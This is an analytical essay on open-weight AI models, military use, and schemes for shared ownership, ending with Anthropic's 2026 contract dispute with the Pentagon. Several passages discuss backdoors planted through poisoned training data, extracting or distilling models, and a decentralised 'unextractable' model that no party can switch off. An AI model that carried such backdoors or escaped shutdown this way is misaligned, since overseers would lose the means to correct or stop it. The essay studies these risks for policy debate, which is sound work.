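Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability *L* months before anyone publishes a model that has it, and its developer warns defenders immediately. Defenders need *D* months to protect everybody, and attackers need *A* months from publication to prepare an attack. People are then exposed for *D* − *L* − *A* months, or not at all if the result is zero or less. If the lead is six months and attackers need one month, a software patch that reaches everyone within three months would arrive in time. A vaccine that takes two years would leave people exposed for 17 months.

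Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones and predicts that this lead will continue. The post is neutral about open weights, but suggests that the lead would allow time to prepare if closed AI were under control and open AI became dangerous. However, the lead exists only because developers keep their strongest models closed for a while, so it is a reason to tolerate publishing older models but gives little support to publishing the newest ones.

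The arguments about inspection and dependence rest on weaker assumptions, at least for models that add little to what attackers can already do. The argument about who may use AI is about freedom, but in Buterin's view it still depends on the balance between attack and defence. If attack becomes much easier than defence, he expects either a constant risk of catastrophe or a self-appointed protector who takes permanent control. Publishing powerful models could then lead to the concentration of power that supporters of publication want to prevent.

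## The case that open models strengthen armies and large companies

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, a 2024 *Nature* article, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West reject the assumption, common among supporters of open weights, that power over AI lies mostly in the weights and that sharing them therefore shares the power. They are also wary of companies that call open models dangerous, because a powerful company can use either that claim or the claim that openness shares power to shape the law. Whittaker and West have separately argued, with the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, that governments worry about weapons AI might one day help to build while armies already use AI for surveillance and targeting.

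### What the large companies keep

The *Nature* article divides an AI system into models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power. A company that publishes its weights gives away the model. Widder, Whittaker and West accept that outsiders benefit from being able to inspect, reuse and build on it. They deny that releasing the model alone weakens the companies that control the other parts.

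Training a successor to a published model still takes a great many specialised chips, which developers usually have to rent from a large cloud company. In January 2025 DeepSeek seemed to weaken this dependence with a model that rivalled OpenAI's latest but used far less computing power in its final training run. *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025), from the AI Now Institute, which West helps to run, argues that cloud companies kept their advantage because models that reason at length need more computing power for each answer, and cheaper answers lead people to ask for more of them. The cloud companies control the supply if computing power stays scarce, and their own costs fall if it becomes plentiful.

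This argument deserves some suspicion because it reaches the same conclusion whatever happens to prices. It does give good reason to think cloud companies will stay rich. But a business that can run an open model on any of five competing clouds depends less on any one supplier than a business whose only supplier owns the model.

The critics have a stronger argument about distribution, because cheap models help companies that already have customers to offer them to. Google can add a model to its search engine and Microsoft can add one to its office software, whereas a startup with the same weights has to find users first. On the day Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17% on the DeepSeek news, shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose.

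Meta can publish a model's weights while keeping to itself the photos and videos that people post on Facebook, which it can use to improve its advertising. Outsiders also learn little from the release about who labelled the training data or how much they earned. Even free software can favour its creators. Many developers build models with PyTorch, developed at Meta, or TensorFlow, developed at Google, and Widder, Whittaker and West argue that the resulting models fit easily into those companies' own systems. Startups often need money from the same companies. Large technology companies supplied two-thirds of investment in generative AI in 2023, according to the AI Now Institute.

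When an army adopts an open model, some of these companies may profit again. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying the department had signed up open-source suppliers, makers of closed models and "infrastructure companies like Microsoft and AWS", Amazon's cloud business. The Pentagon could therefore use Nvidia's Nemotron model for free but still pay for the Nvidia chips and Amazon data centres that run it.

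### "Mind the Gap" and the uses of AI in targeting

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that the policy debate focuses too much on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a danger they consider hypothetical. They worry instead about military use of AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR), which means finding people and things and deciding which to attack.

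The paper's main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems that the Israeli army used in Gaza and that relied on personal data. According to the paper, they helped cause many civilian deaths. None of the three was a foundation model (the kind of large general-purpose model behind ChatGPT), but the paper treats them as a precedent. It also cites companies that offered general-purpose models for similar work. One defence contractor, Primer Technologies, advertised software that would write targeting reports from public sources, which are often full of errors and deliberate deception.

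The precedent looks more relevant now than it did in 2024. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, write that militaries now use large language models in their work in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, and that the models are already contributing to deaths.

#### Personal data as a military resource

Developers train foundation models on text and images that include personal information copied from websites or bought from data brokers. Some of that information ends up in the weights. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that an army or foreign intelligence service can use the model to draw conclusions about the people in the data, so information collected for advertising may help someone compile a list of targets.

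In a demonstration with Meta's smart glasses, a face-recognition service matched a stranger's face to web pages, and a language model read the pages and worked out the person's name, job and other details. This only partly supports the argument for removing personal data from training sets. The details came from pages the model read at the time, so a model trained without any personal data could probably have done the same. An army also has its own intercepts and drone footage to feed into a model. Removing personal data from training sets would protect people from some kinds of exposure, but models would still have the general ability to sort through surveillance records.

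#### Why controls on compute or weights miss the problem

A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that almost no model at the time had reached the threshold, and that developers had matched large models with much less computing power. A small system built for one military task can also outperform a general model at that task.

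They are equally doubtful about keeping weights secret. People who can only send questions to a closed model can sometimes recover pieces of its training data from the answers, or use the answers to train an imitation of the model. The paper concludes that such attacks make the debate over publishing weights "futile", which goes too far. One study it cites, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, is about extracting part of a model, which is much less useful to an army than a complete file it can run offline.

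#### Why the same models may weaken an army

An army that adopts a commercial model also inherits whatever went wrong during its development. Someone may have planted a backdoor through text on websites that developers copy, or a contractor who scored the model's answers during training may have deliberately rewarded bad ones. Engineers of military systems normally guard against sabotage through traceability, documenting every component and stage of development. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that nobody can do this for a commercial foundation model because so much unknown data and labour went into it. They quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who said that such models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations.

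Khlaaf and colleagues suggest separating military AI from commercial models and from civilians' personal data. Governments would require full traceability for military systems and restrict the flow of personal data, including into models that companies then sell. They would also assess whether armies could build their own models without commercial material. But Khlaaf and colleagues say that even a purely military model would make mistakes, and that enemies might still extract data from it by observing its output.

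If an army kept its AI separate from civilian models by training and running its own, it would hold the weights, choose the users, see how they used the model and decide when to stop. Civilian companies would not have to take part, but they also could not refuse uses they objected to. The Pentagon has instead put more commercial models on its classified networks.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) find that AI companies' safety frameworks have no limits comparable to the permitted failure rates that engineers in other safety-critical fields set before they approve a system. At the lowest of four common levels, a protective system may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, while at the highest it may fail at most 0.01% of the time. A system that had to catch 1,000 mistaken targets would miss between 10 and 100 at the lowest level and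 probably none at the highest. Khlaaf and West think elected governments should set such limits for AI.

### Volunteers' unpaid work

Volunteers write some of the software that people use to run open models, and they publish fine-tuned versions for anyone to use. An army can use all of this without asking. If it would otherwise have paid engineers to do the same work, the volunteers have in effect subsidised it, even if they never wanted to help it. Projects that follow the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI can't exclude military users, because the definition requires freedom to use a system for any purpose (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025).

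The argument that openly shared work strengthens large companies is well established. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (2022) notes that OpenAI's GPT-3 depended on text from Wikipedia editors and Reddit users, and that cloud companies benefit greatly from volunteers' work on the Linux operating system. GPT-3 was a closed model, so a developer can benefit from unpaid work without releasing its model.

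*Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) examines the US Department of Defense's calls for grant applications from 2007 to 2023 and describes the department's funding of academic AI research as a form of "enlistment". Unlike academics who apply for a military grant, who know where the money comes from, a volunteer who fixes a bug in a popular program usually doesn't know that an army uses it.

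The size of the subsidy is hard to estimate because armies rarely publish lists of the free tools they use. It may save the Pentagon only a little money, while a poor army or a militia might have no other way to get the work done. Hospitals and rival armies get the same help, so "subsidy to armed forces" is a rather selective description. The complaint is strongest when organisers recruit volunteers for a peaceful purpose without warning them that armies can use the result.

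### Which harms depend on ownership

Armies would still make AI-assisted targeting mistakes if every developer stopped publishing weights, because they didn't need open models to begin with. Claude was already running on classified networks, as part of Palantir's Maven software, when Michael described open source as "a new effort here at the department". OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024, according to AI Now Institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*, and Meta opened its Llama models to the US military the same year.

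Closing models would not make the targeting process more reliable either. In Democracy Now!'s August 2026 interview *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Khlaaf described military AI as several algorithms in a chain, each passing its flaws to the next. If four algorithms were each right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all four would be right only about 66% of the time. Khlaaf added that people tend to accept a system's recommendation without checking the evidence. These objections apply to military AI in general. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) accordingly calls on companies and states to stop supplying any AI system for use in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

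The problem of personal data would also remain, since developers of closed models train on the web too, as would the risk of poisoned training data. However, an enemy without the model's weights would find it somewhat harder to prepare an attack, because someone who has them can practise on an exact copy for as long as they like.

Armies and armed groups that no company will supply would lose the most without open-weight models, but even the well-supplied US military sees advantages in them. CSET's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025) summarises a *WIRED* report that the armed forces and their contractors were interested in secure, offline systems they could customise.

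If developers stopped publishing open models, the industry would probably become even more concentrated, because businesses would have fewer models to choose from. This is consistent with Widder, Whittaker and West, who argue that openness is not enough to spread power but don't claim that closed models would spread it better.

### What outsiders can learn from an open model

TechSpot reports that Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, says "safety and security is frankly enhanced with open-source". Huang has a commercial interest because Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, but openness could answer part of the critics' complaint. A developer that published its training data along with the weights would provide some of the traceability that Khlaaf and colleagues want. However, publishing the training data would also expose any personal data in it.

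Critics of military AI also benefit from access to models. *Mind the Gap* relies partly on simulations in which ordinary commercial models often made decisions that escalated a conflict. Researchers may not need the weights for such experiments, since they can also send scenarios to a closed model, but they can do so only while its owner allows it.

Testing a model is very different from testing what an army does with it. Khlaaf and West compare the problem to aviation, where regulators approve each aircraft design against specific requirements rather than applying one general test to every kind of vehicle. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) similarly argues that researchers learn little from standard model tests about how officers behave when they are short of time, under orders and inclined to trust the machine.

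Outsiders would need military records to study how armed forces use open models, and governments keep most of those records secret. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (July 2026), Senator Warren's office complained that the Pentagon had not released meaningful information about the safeguards in its AI contracts or told Congress and the public how it uses these tools. Anyone can download Nemotron, but the download contains no record of what the Pentagon asks it to do or how often officers overrule it.

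## The case for collective ownership with shared control

Contributors, citizens or states that own a model together can refuse a user access only if they have a procedure for making decisions and enough control over the weights to enforce them. Many proposals for collective ownership provide only one of these.

Collective ownership differs from local ownership. At an online meeting described in Peace Magazine's *Shall We Democratize AI?* (2026), the technologist Brian von Herzen argued for putting AI "in the hands of the many", with models that communities run on their own inexpensive computers. A village can decide how to use its own copy of a model, but it has no say over how an army uses a copy it has downloaded.

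### Public and volunteer projects

More than a thousand researchers took part in BigScience, the collaboration that built BLOOM in 2021 and 2022. Hugging Face coordinated the work, and French public research bodies provided time on Jean Zay, a state-owned supercomputer. Working groups on subjects such as data, training and ethics settled most questions by discussion. The participants wrote an ethical charter and a licence restricting how the model could be used, then released the weights in July 2022.

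Participants in the BLOOM project had a real say in whether and how to publish the model. After its release, their only power over it came from the licence, because nobody held a voting share and no committee had to approve new users.

Three Swiss public institutions, the federal universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, released the AI model Apertus in September 2025. They published it under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that doesn't restrict what people use the software for, so armies may use it too. Swiss taxpayers own Apertus only in the sense that they own the universities. Switzerland holds several referendums a year, but the institutions decided on the release without one.

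Swisscom, a telecoms company majority-owned by the Swiss state, offers Apertus to businesses as a hosted service. Swisscom can turn a customer away, but the customer can then download the same model for free. A public body could keep the power to refuse users by hosting a model without ever publishing its weights, but researchers would then lose much of what attracted them to BLOOM and Apertus.

### Networks that pay contributors in ownership

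In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) doubts that anyone will keep giving away models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. A company that has fallen behind may publish its early models to attract developers, but it eventually has to recover the cost. Long proposes giving people part-ownership of a model in return for the computing power they contribute to training it. His laboratory, Pluralis Research, develops the technology for networks that train models this way and would benefit if they caught on.

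He thinks goodwill alone can't attract enough hardware. The largest volunteer computing effort he found, a project that simulated proteins during the Covid-19 pandemic, peaked at less than 1% of the theoretical computing power of the chips that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. Bitcoin miners, who work for money, drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, roughly 70 times as much power as Meta's chips would. But mining computers hardly need to communicate with each other, so the comparison is better evidence of how much hardware payment can attract than of what such a network could train.

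In Long's scheme, each contributor's computer does part of the training and the network checks the work. It can do this by taking a deposit from every contributor, repeating a sample of the calculations, and destroying the deposit of anyone caught cheating. Contributors whose work passes receive credentials in proportion to the computing they did. People need credentials to use the finished model, and contributors can sell theirs to customers.

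Ownership therefore goes mostly to those with the most hardware. Long accepts that these owners will have more influence, but expects power to be less concentrated than it is among today's companies. He also thinks small countries could contribute their computers and gain a share in a model they could not afford alone. A defence ministry with its own data centre could earn a share in the same way.

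Long says little about military use. He mentions that OpenAI dropped its ban and argues that guaranteed access to strong models would ease competition between states, which is an argument for giving armies access. He says many participants would have to agree before anyone could alter the model for harmful purposes, but he sets no voting rule. The credentials he proposes would also be hard to keep from a particular buyer, since an army could get them through an intermediary.

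### How a model can work in pieces

The credentials are worth something only if nobody can copy the model. Anyone with a full copy could run it in a single data centre at lower cost than the network, leaving customers little reason to pay the contributors. Long therefore requires that extracting a usable copy take more computing power than training the model from scratch.

The network can start by splitting the model across participants' computers. A language model processes text in layers, each working on the output of the one before. One computer can hold the first few layers and send its results to a second computer that holds the next few, and so on until the last computer produces the answer. Everyone with credentials can use the model, although no participant has all of it.

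A thief could still collect the pieces one at a time by repeatedly leaving the network and rejoining under new names. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *Unextractable Protocol Models* by periodically changing the pieces so that those collected at different times don't work together.

In a simple numerical example, the first piece multiplies its input by 4 and the second multiplies the result by 5, so the whole model multiplies by 20.

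1. The network picks the number 2 at random. It doubles the first piece to 8 and halves the second to 2.5. The model still multiplies by 20.
2. Later the network picks 5. The first piece becomes 40 and the second 0.5, and the model still multiplies by 20.
3. A thief who copied the first piece after step 1 and the second after step 2 has 8 and 0.5. Together they multiply by 4, which is wrong.

A thief could guess one missing number, so the real method uses large tables of numbers called matrices. If *V* is the last matrix in one piece and *U* the first in the next, the network picks a random matrix *T* that has an inverse, then replaces *V* with *VT* and *U* with *T*⁻¹*U*, so that the two changes cancel out. In one model that Long and colleagues tested, *T* has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns. The computers delete *T* after using it. Newcomers must wait two rounds for a piece, because someone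 with pieces from consecutive rounds could work out how to make them fit.

Long and colleagues used the method to apply 10,000 rounds of changes to two small published models, the larger with about a billion weights, and the quality of the models' predictions barely changed. Changing the pieces every 30 seconds would slow answers by about 3%.

The researchers also simulated a theft by assembling mismatched layers of the larger model. The result at first predicted text about as badly as an untrained model. Repairing it by further training took at least 60% of the computing power needed to train a model of the same quality from scratch. That would stop almost any individual, but it falls short of the standard Long set in 2024, which was more than 100%. A state that wanted its own copy might still steal the layers to save up to 40% of the computing power.

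#### How large a participant the network can tolerate

Long and colleagues also estimate how likely a thief is to collect a full set of pieces that fit together. For the best-protected design, they put the chance at roughly (*n* − 2) × (3*pR*)^*S*, where *n* is the number of rounds, *p* is the thief's share of all the computers in the network, *R* is the number of copies of each piece, and *S* is the number of pieces.

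If a network splits a model into 30 pieces, keeps ten copies of each and changes them every 30 seconds, a thief with 1% of the computers would have about a one in five billion chance of success over a year. With 4%, 3*pR* is 1.2 and the formula gives a number above 1, so it no longer offers any assurance. Keeping fewer copies would help, but the model would then be more likely to fail when computers dropped out.

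Long and colleagues assume that no attacker has more than a tiny share of the network's computing power. This assumption is reasonable for a criminal but less so for a government. A state that joined openly could hold several per cent of the computers and would be hard to exclude if it used many names.

They tested all this in simulations on single machines, so nobody yet knows how well it would work across the internet. They also describe an attack that takes fewer resources. If the same input passes through the network in two different rounds, a thief who sees the results both times may be able to calculate the missing matrix. They think a network could easily prevent this. However, the method doesn't stop paying customers from distilling the model.

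### A model without an off switch

A company can stop a closed model by shutting down its servers. A model that a network holds in pieces keeps working as long as enough participants stay online to run every piece. It would fail if everyone with a copy of one piece left at once, but the network keeps spare copies to prevent that.

Long calls this the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the most serious long-term risk of his proposal. Participants who thought the model had become dangerous would have to persuade the others to give up their income from it, and persuade newcomers not to replace those who left. The more useful the model, the more income everyone would have to forgo.

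Long describes an emergency measure in which outsiders join the network in large numbers during training and deliberately submit bad work, accepting the loss of their deposits. This could succeed if the network checked only a sample of the work, but a network that could check everything with little computation would reject the bad submissions. The measure also would not help once the model was finished. Long thinks the only option left might then be to physically disrupt the communications infrastructure.

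He still concludes that his approach would be safer overall than leaving frontier models to a few companies. The training methods and data would be public, which he claims would remove the whole danger of poisoned models. Publishing them probably wouldn't, because a public list of billions of documents doesn't show which 250 someone wrote to plant a backdoor.

Long and colleagues are more cautious in 2026. They concede that outsiders could not inspect or disable the weights of an unextractable model, and that people might use one to run harmful services without fear of a takedown. They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model and enforce rules on its use, but such rules are hard to enforce when some participants can ignore them and keep the model running.

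Because no single company would control such a network, a government could not force it to serve its army by threatening one. Participants who had agreed to serve the army and later regretted it would also lack a company to ask for help.

### Ownership by states

States already have courts, police and treaties to enforce joint decisions, but they also have armies. Most proposals for international ownership concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any economically useful task as well as people.

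#### A single permitted laboratory

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose an international laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Countries that signed its treaty would require cloud companies to block any outside training run above a suggested threshold of 10^24 operations. The laboratory would keep its most sensitive systems off the internet and share benefits such as new medicines with all members.

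Hausenloy and colleagues propose no rules for voting or military use. Such rules would matter a great deal, since whoever controlled the laboratory would control the only models of their kind. They also suggest that many countries could join the ban while fewer took part in the most advanced research. A country might therefore give up its own development and know little about what the laboratory was building, or for whom.

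#### CERN and its ban on military work

The rule is much clearer at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, whose *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires it to have "no concern with work for military requirements". Each member state has one vote, and a simple majority settles most matters. New research programmes need approval from two-thirds of all members, and admitting a new member requires unanimous approval.

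Every member has to accept a change to the convention in writing, so a single country could keep the military ban in place for as long as it remained a member.

The article of CERN's convention that bans military work also requires CERN to publish its results. Publication suits particle physics because measurements of short-lived particles have little direct military use. An AI laboratory with the same two rules would do no military work, but armies could still download the models it published.

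Many people have proposed a "CERN for AI", but they don't all mean the same thing. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, defines it as shared AI infrastructure that a global scientific community would run "for civilian rather than military purposes". Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* describes a European institution that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. Its member countries, initially European states and partners such as Canada, would have ultimate control. A board of their representatives would protect its mission, and two independent expert boards would advise on whether the work served that mission and on scaling and deployment.

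The Centre for Future Generations wants strong protection for model weights, so its proposed CERN for AI would not have to publish everything as CERN does. But it also wants the institution to improve Europe's cybersecurity, which is hard to separate from defence. A model that finds faults in power grid software is useful both to engineers repairing the software and to an army trying to shut down the grid. The European Union has announced a smaller project, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which the Centre thinks could become the research hub of a CERN for AI.

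#### The satellite model

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, prefers the example of Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a worldwide network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that countries voted in proportion to their use of the system. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and the first agreement guaranteed it at least 50.5%.

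At Intelsat, fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the vote, which meant winning over at least one European country. If members could not agree on a budget, contract or launch within 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. A new agreement in 1973 capped the American share at 40%. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001, so even a successful collective may not remain collectively owned.

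Intelsat did not prevent military use of satellites. The US Department of Defense influenced the choice of satellite and wanted to use the civilian network for all but classified messages, while armed forces built separate systems for secret communications. Forethought expects AGI to matter far more to armies than satellites did, which might make the United States less willing to share it. It suggests limiting membership to close allies, or giving full technical access only to a few founders. It adds that AI might be able to monitor whether members were using the shared models for military purposes.

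Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a plan based on this history, which its author calls a work in progress. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and eight other founding countries would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that refrained from training their own frontier models. Governments and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies' shares would carry no votes.

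Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States could block any of these but could not pass one alone. Forethought proposes letting the US "call the shots day to day" because it thinks the US would not join otherwise.

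For major decisions, the draft treaty attached to the plan mentions only the two-thirds vote, not the founders' separate agreement. That could make the American position much stronger. If companies bought the whole 23% and their non-voting shares were not counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the vote, enough to pass major decisions alone.

The plan does not bar military use, but it would commit members not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty. It lists deploying a model as a major decision, but it is unclear whether supplying an already deployed model to another army would count as one. If it didn't, the United States could approve the supply without anyone else's vote.

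Forethought also wants the founders to be able to enforce their decisions. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and at least six founders would have to agree before anyone could unlock them. Forethought acknowledges that this encryption may not be technically feasible. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to switches that could shut down the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. The model could therefore be shut off, unlike one in a Pluralis network. If one founder could use the switches alone, New Zealand could shut down a data centre in Texas, though American engineers could then disconnect the switch.

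### A vote on a defence ministry's licence

In a hypothetical example, a collective owns a language model and has issued one million voting shares, which trade at $50 each. A defence ministry asks for a licence to use the model to summarise surveillance reports, and the shareholders will decide by a simple majority of the votes cast.

The ministry would need 500,001 shares to be certain of winning, which would cost about $25 million. The agreements the Pentagon signed with four AI companies in 2025 were each worth up to eight times that.

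The ministry may need far fewer shares, because small shareholders often don't vote. If only 200,000 shares (20%) are voted, including the ministry's own, it can win the licence with 100,001. That is just over 10% of all the shares, worth about $5 million. If other shareholders cast 200,000 votes, all against the licence, the ministry would need 200,001 shares, worth about $10 million.

Buying so many shares would push up the price, but the ministry could buy slowly or pay shareholders for their votes. It might not need to buy shares or votes. If it offered $8 million a year for the licence and the collective shared out the money, each $50 share would earn $8 a year. People who had joined to make money, as Long expects most contributors to do, would have a good reason to vote yes.

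The collective could protect itself with different rules:

- **A minimum turnout.** If at least half of all shares had to take part, the ministry would need at least 250,001 votes, worth about $12.5 million.
- **One vote per member.** The ministry could no longer buy a majority of votes by buying shares. The collective would have to check identities, though, or the ministry could invent members.
- **A ban in the founding rules.** As at CERN, members could require everyone's consent to remove it. With thousands of members this would be nearly impossible, even if most of them later wanted to help a military hospital.

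The effect of these rules depends on who holds the weights. If the collective has already published them, the ministry's engineers could download the model even if the shareholders rejected the request almost unanimously. The vote would still affect whether the collective helped with installation and whether it published the next version.

If the collective hosts the model and has never released the weights, its members can deny the ministry access by voting against the licence, provided the people who run the servers obey the vote. The members could also approve the licence for a year, monitor how the ministry used the model, and then vote to end it. They would lose that option if they let the ministry install its own copy on a sealed network.

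If a network holds the model in pieces, its software has to enforce the vote by rejecting the ministry's requests. The ministry could try to get around this by buying credentials through another company. Most participants would not notice, because a computer in the middle of the model receives only long lists of numbers and can't easily tell whether they represent a surveillance report or a recipe.

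Withdrawing a licence would be harder still. Members who objected could disconnect their computers, but the ministry could offer to pay the others to stay. If those members ignored the vote, the ministry might need only one working copy of each piece, which could mean as few as 30 computers in the 30-piece network described earlier.

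## Can a model's owner refuse military use?

Meta used a licence to bar armed forces from using its published Llama models. Anthropic, which did not publish Claude, used contract terms to bar its use in two kinds of military work. Neither company could see what an army was doing with its model or switch it off.

### What use-based licences forbid

BLOOM's licence forbids 13 uses, including breaking the law, exploiting children, harassing others, giving medical advice and helping the police predict who will commit a crime. The list doesn't mention military use, so an army could plan fuel deliveries with BLOOM without breaching the licence. Using BLOOM to compile a list of people to attack might breach a clause against spreading personal information to harm someone, but a court would have to decide.

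Meta was more direct. Its usage policy for Llama 2 banned "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage".

Neither licence counts as open source under the Open Source Definition, a list of ten criteria maintained by the Open Source Initiative. Under the sixth criterion, a licence may not stop anyone from using a program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. The Initiative explains that it mainly wanted to prevent licences that shut out commercial users, but the rule also protects military users.

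The rule also has a practical reason. A large program may contain hundreds of components by different authors. If one author barred armies, another barred oil companies and a third barred fertility clinics, people could use the whole program only for purposes that none of the authors had forbidden. If a program has 200 components and each has a 1% chance of carrying a ban that affects a particular user, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. This reason is weaker for AI models, because a developer usually starts from one published model and has one licence to read.

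### What it takes to enforce a licence

The owner first has to find out about the breach, which is difficult when the model runs on an army's own computers.

The owner then needs a court with power over the user. Under Llama 2's licence, disputes go to California courts, which have little power over a military academy in Beijing. Foreign states are also usually immune from lawsuits over their military activities.

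Finally, the court has to be able to order something useful. Llama 2's licence lets Meta end the agreement with anyone who breaches it, and that person must then delete the model, but Meta has no way of checking that they do. If the US government uses a copyrighted work without permission, the owner can claim compensation but can't get a court order to stop the use. Compensation for a model that Meta gives away might be small, and it is still unsettled whether copyright protects model weights.

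Licences affect people who intend to obey them. A defence contractor, for example, has lawyers who read the terms and a reputation to protect, so a ban on military use can keep a model out of its products even if nobody sues.

### ChatBIT and Meta's change of policy

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had used an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters to build a military tool called ChatBIT. The six researchers came from three institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. They had described the work in a paper that June.

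The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to answer questions, process intelligence and help with operational decisions. They claimed that it outperformed some other models roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but did not say how they measured this or whether anyone had put the tool into service. Joelle Pineau, then head of AI research at Meta, doubted that so little data could have added much ability.

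Meta called the use unauthorised and contrary to its policy, but could do little else. Even if it declared the licence void, the researchers would still have the model file. Meta learned of the project only because the researchers published their work, and an army would probably not allow them to publish anything valuable enough to hide.

Meta also said that one outdated American model was irrelevant given how much China was spending on AI. This is a fair point about ChatBIT's military value, especially as Chinese military users have since turned to DeepSeek's models, but it doesn't make the ban any more effective.

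A few days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that American defence and national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Its partners included Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Scale AI presented a military version, Defense Llama, the same day, so Meta had almost certainly made its decision before Reuters published. Meta extended the permission to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in 2025 to other allies, including France, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

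American agencies and contractors needed Meta's permission because they meant to follow the licence, while the Chinese researchers had gone ahead without it. The ban therefore probably held back the American military more than the Chinese one until Meta changed its policy.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

Anthropic's restrictions began as an ordinary part of its business with the US government. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers.

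Claude Gov came with looser rules than the public version. Judge Rita Lin described them in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Military users could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and to carry out offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. They could not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person making the decision.

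These two limits existed only in the contract. Claude Gov gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores, and the scoring software couldn't block anything. If an officer had used Claude to sort through Americans' messages, Anthropic would not have known.

The Pentagon accepted this arrangement for some time. Its security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for top-secret work with both limits in force.

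### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

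Anthropic had a different reason for each. It did not think Claude was reliable enough to control lethal weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, it thought AI made possible things that existing law was not written to cover. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers on Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of personal data, which American agencies may buy from companies and analyse as they like, with some exceptions such as certain phone location records. In the past they could not afford to have people read millions of messages, but an AI model could read them all and give every citizen a score for presumed loyalty.

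The post makes a similar argument about weapons. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and the Pentagon can rewrite it. A supplier that agrees to all lawful uses therefore lets its customer decide part of what the contract allows.

The Pentagon's main objection was that a private company should not have a veto over military decisions. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said Anthropic had suggested in a meeting that officers could telephone for permission if they needed an exception. He saw this as giving the company a role in operations. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn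 down its business, but thinks a supplier creates dangerous uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on.

Commanders need to know beforehand whether a tool will be available, and they can plan around limits stated in advance, as Anthropic's were. Requiring commanders to get a company's permission in real time is harder to defend, since nobody wants to wait for an answer during an attack. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operations beyond its usage rules.

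### The designation

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats conflicted, because the first treated Claude as too dangerous to use and the second as essential.

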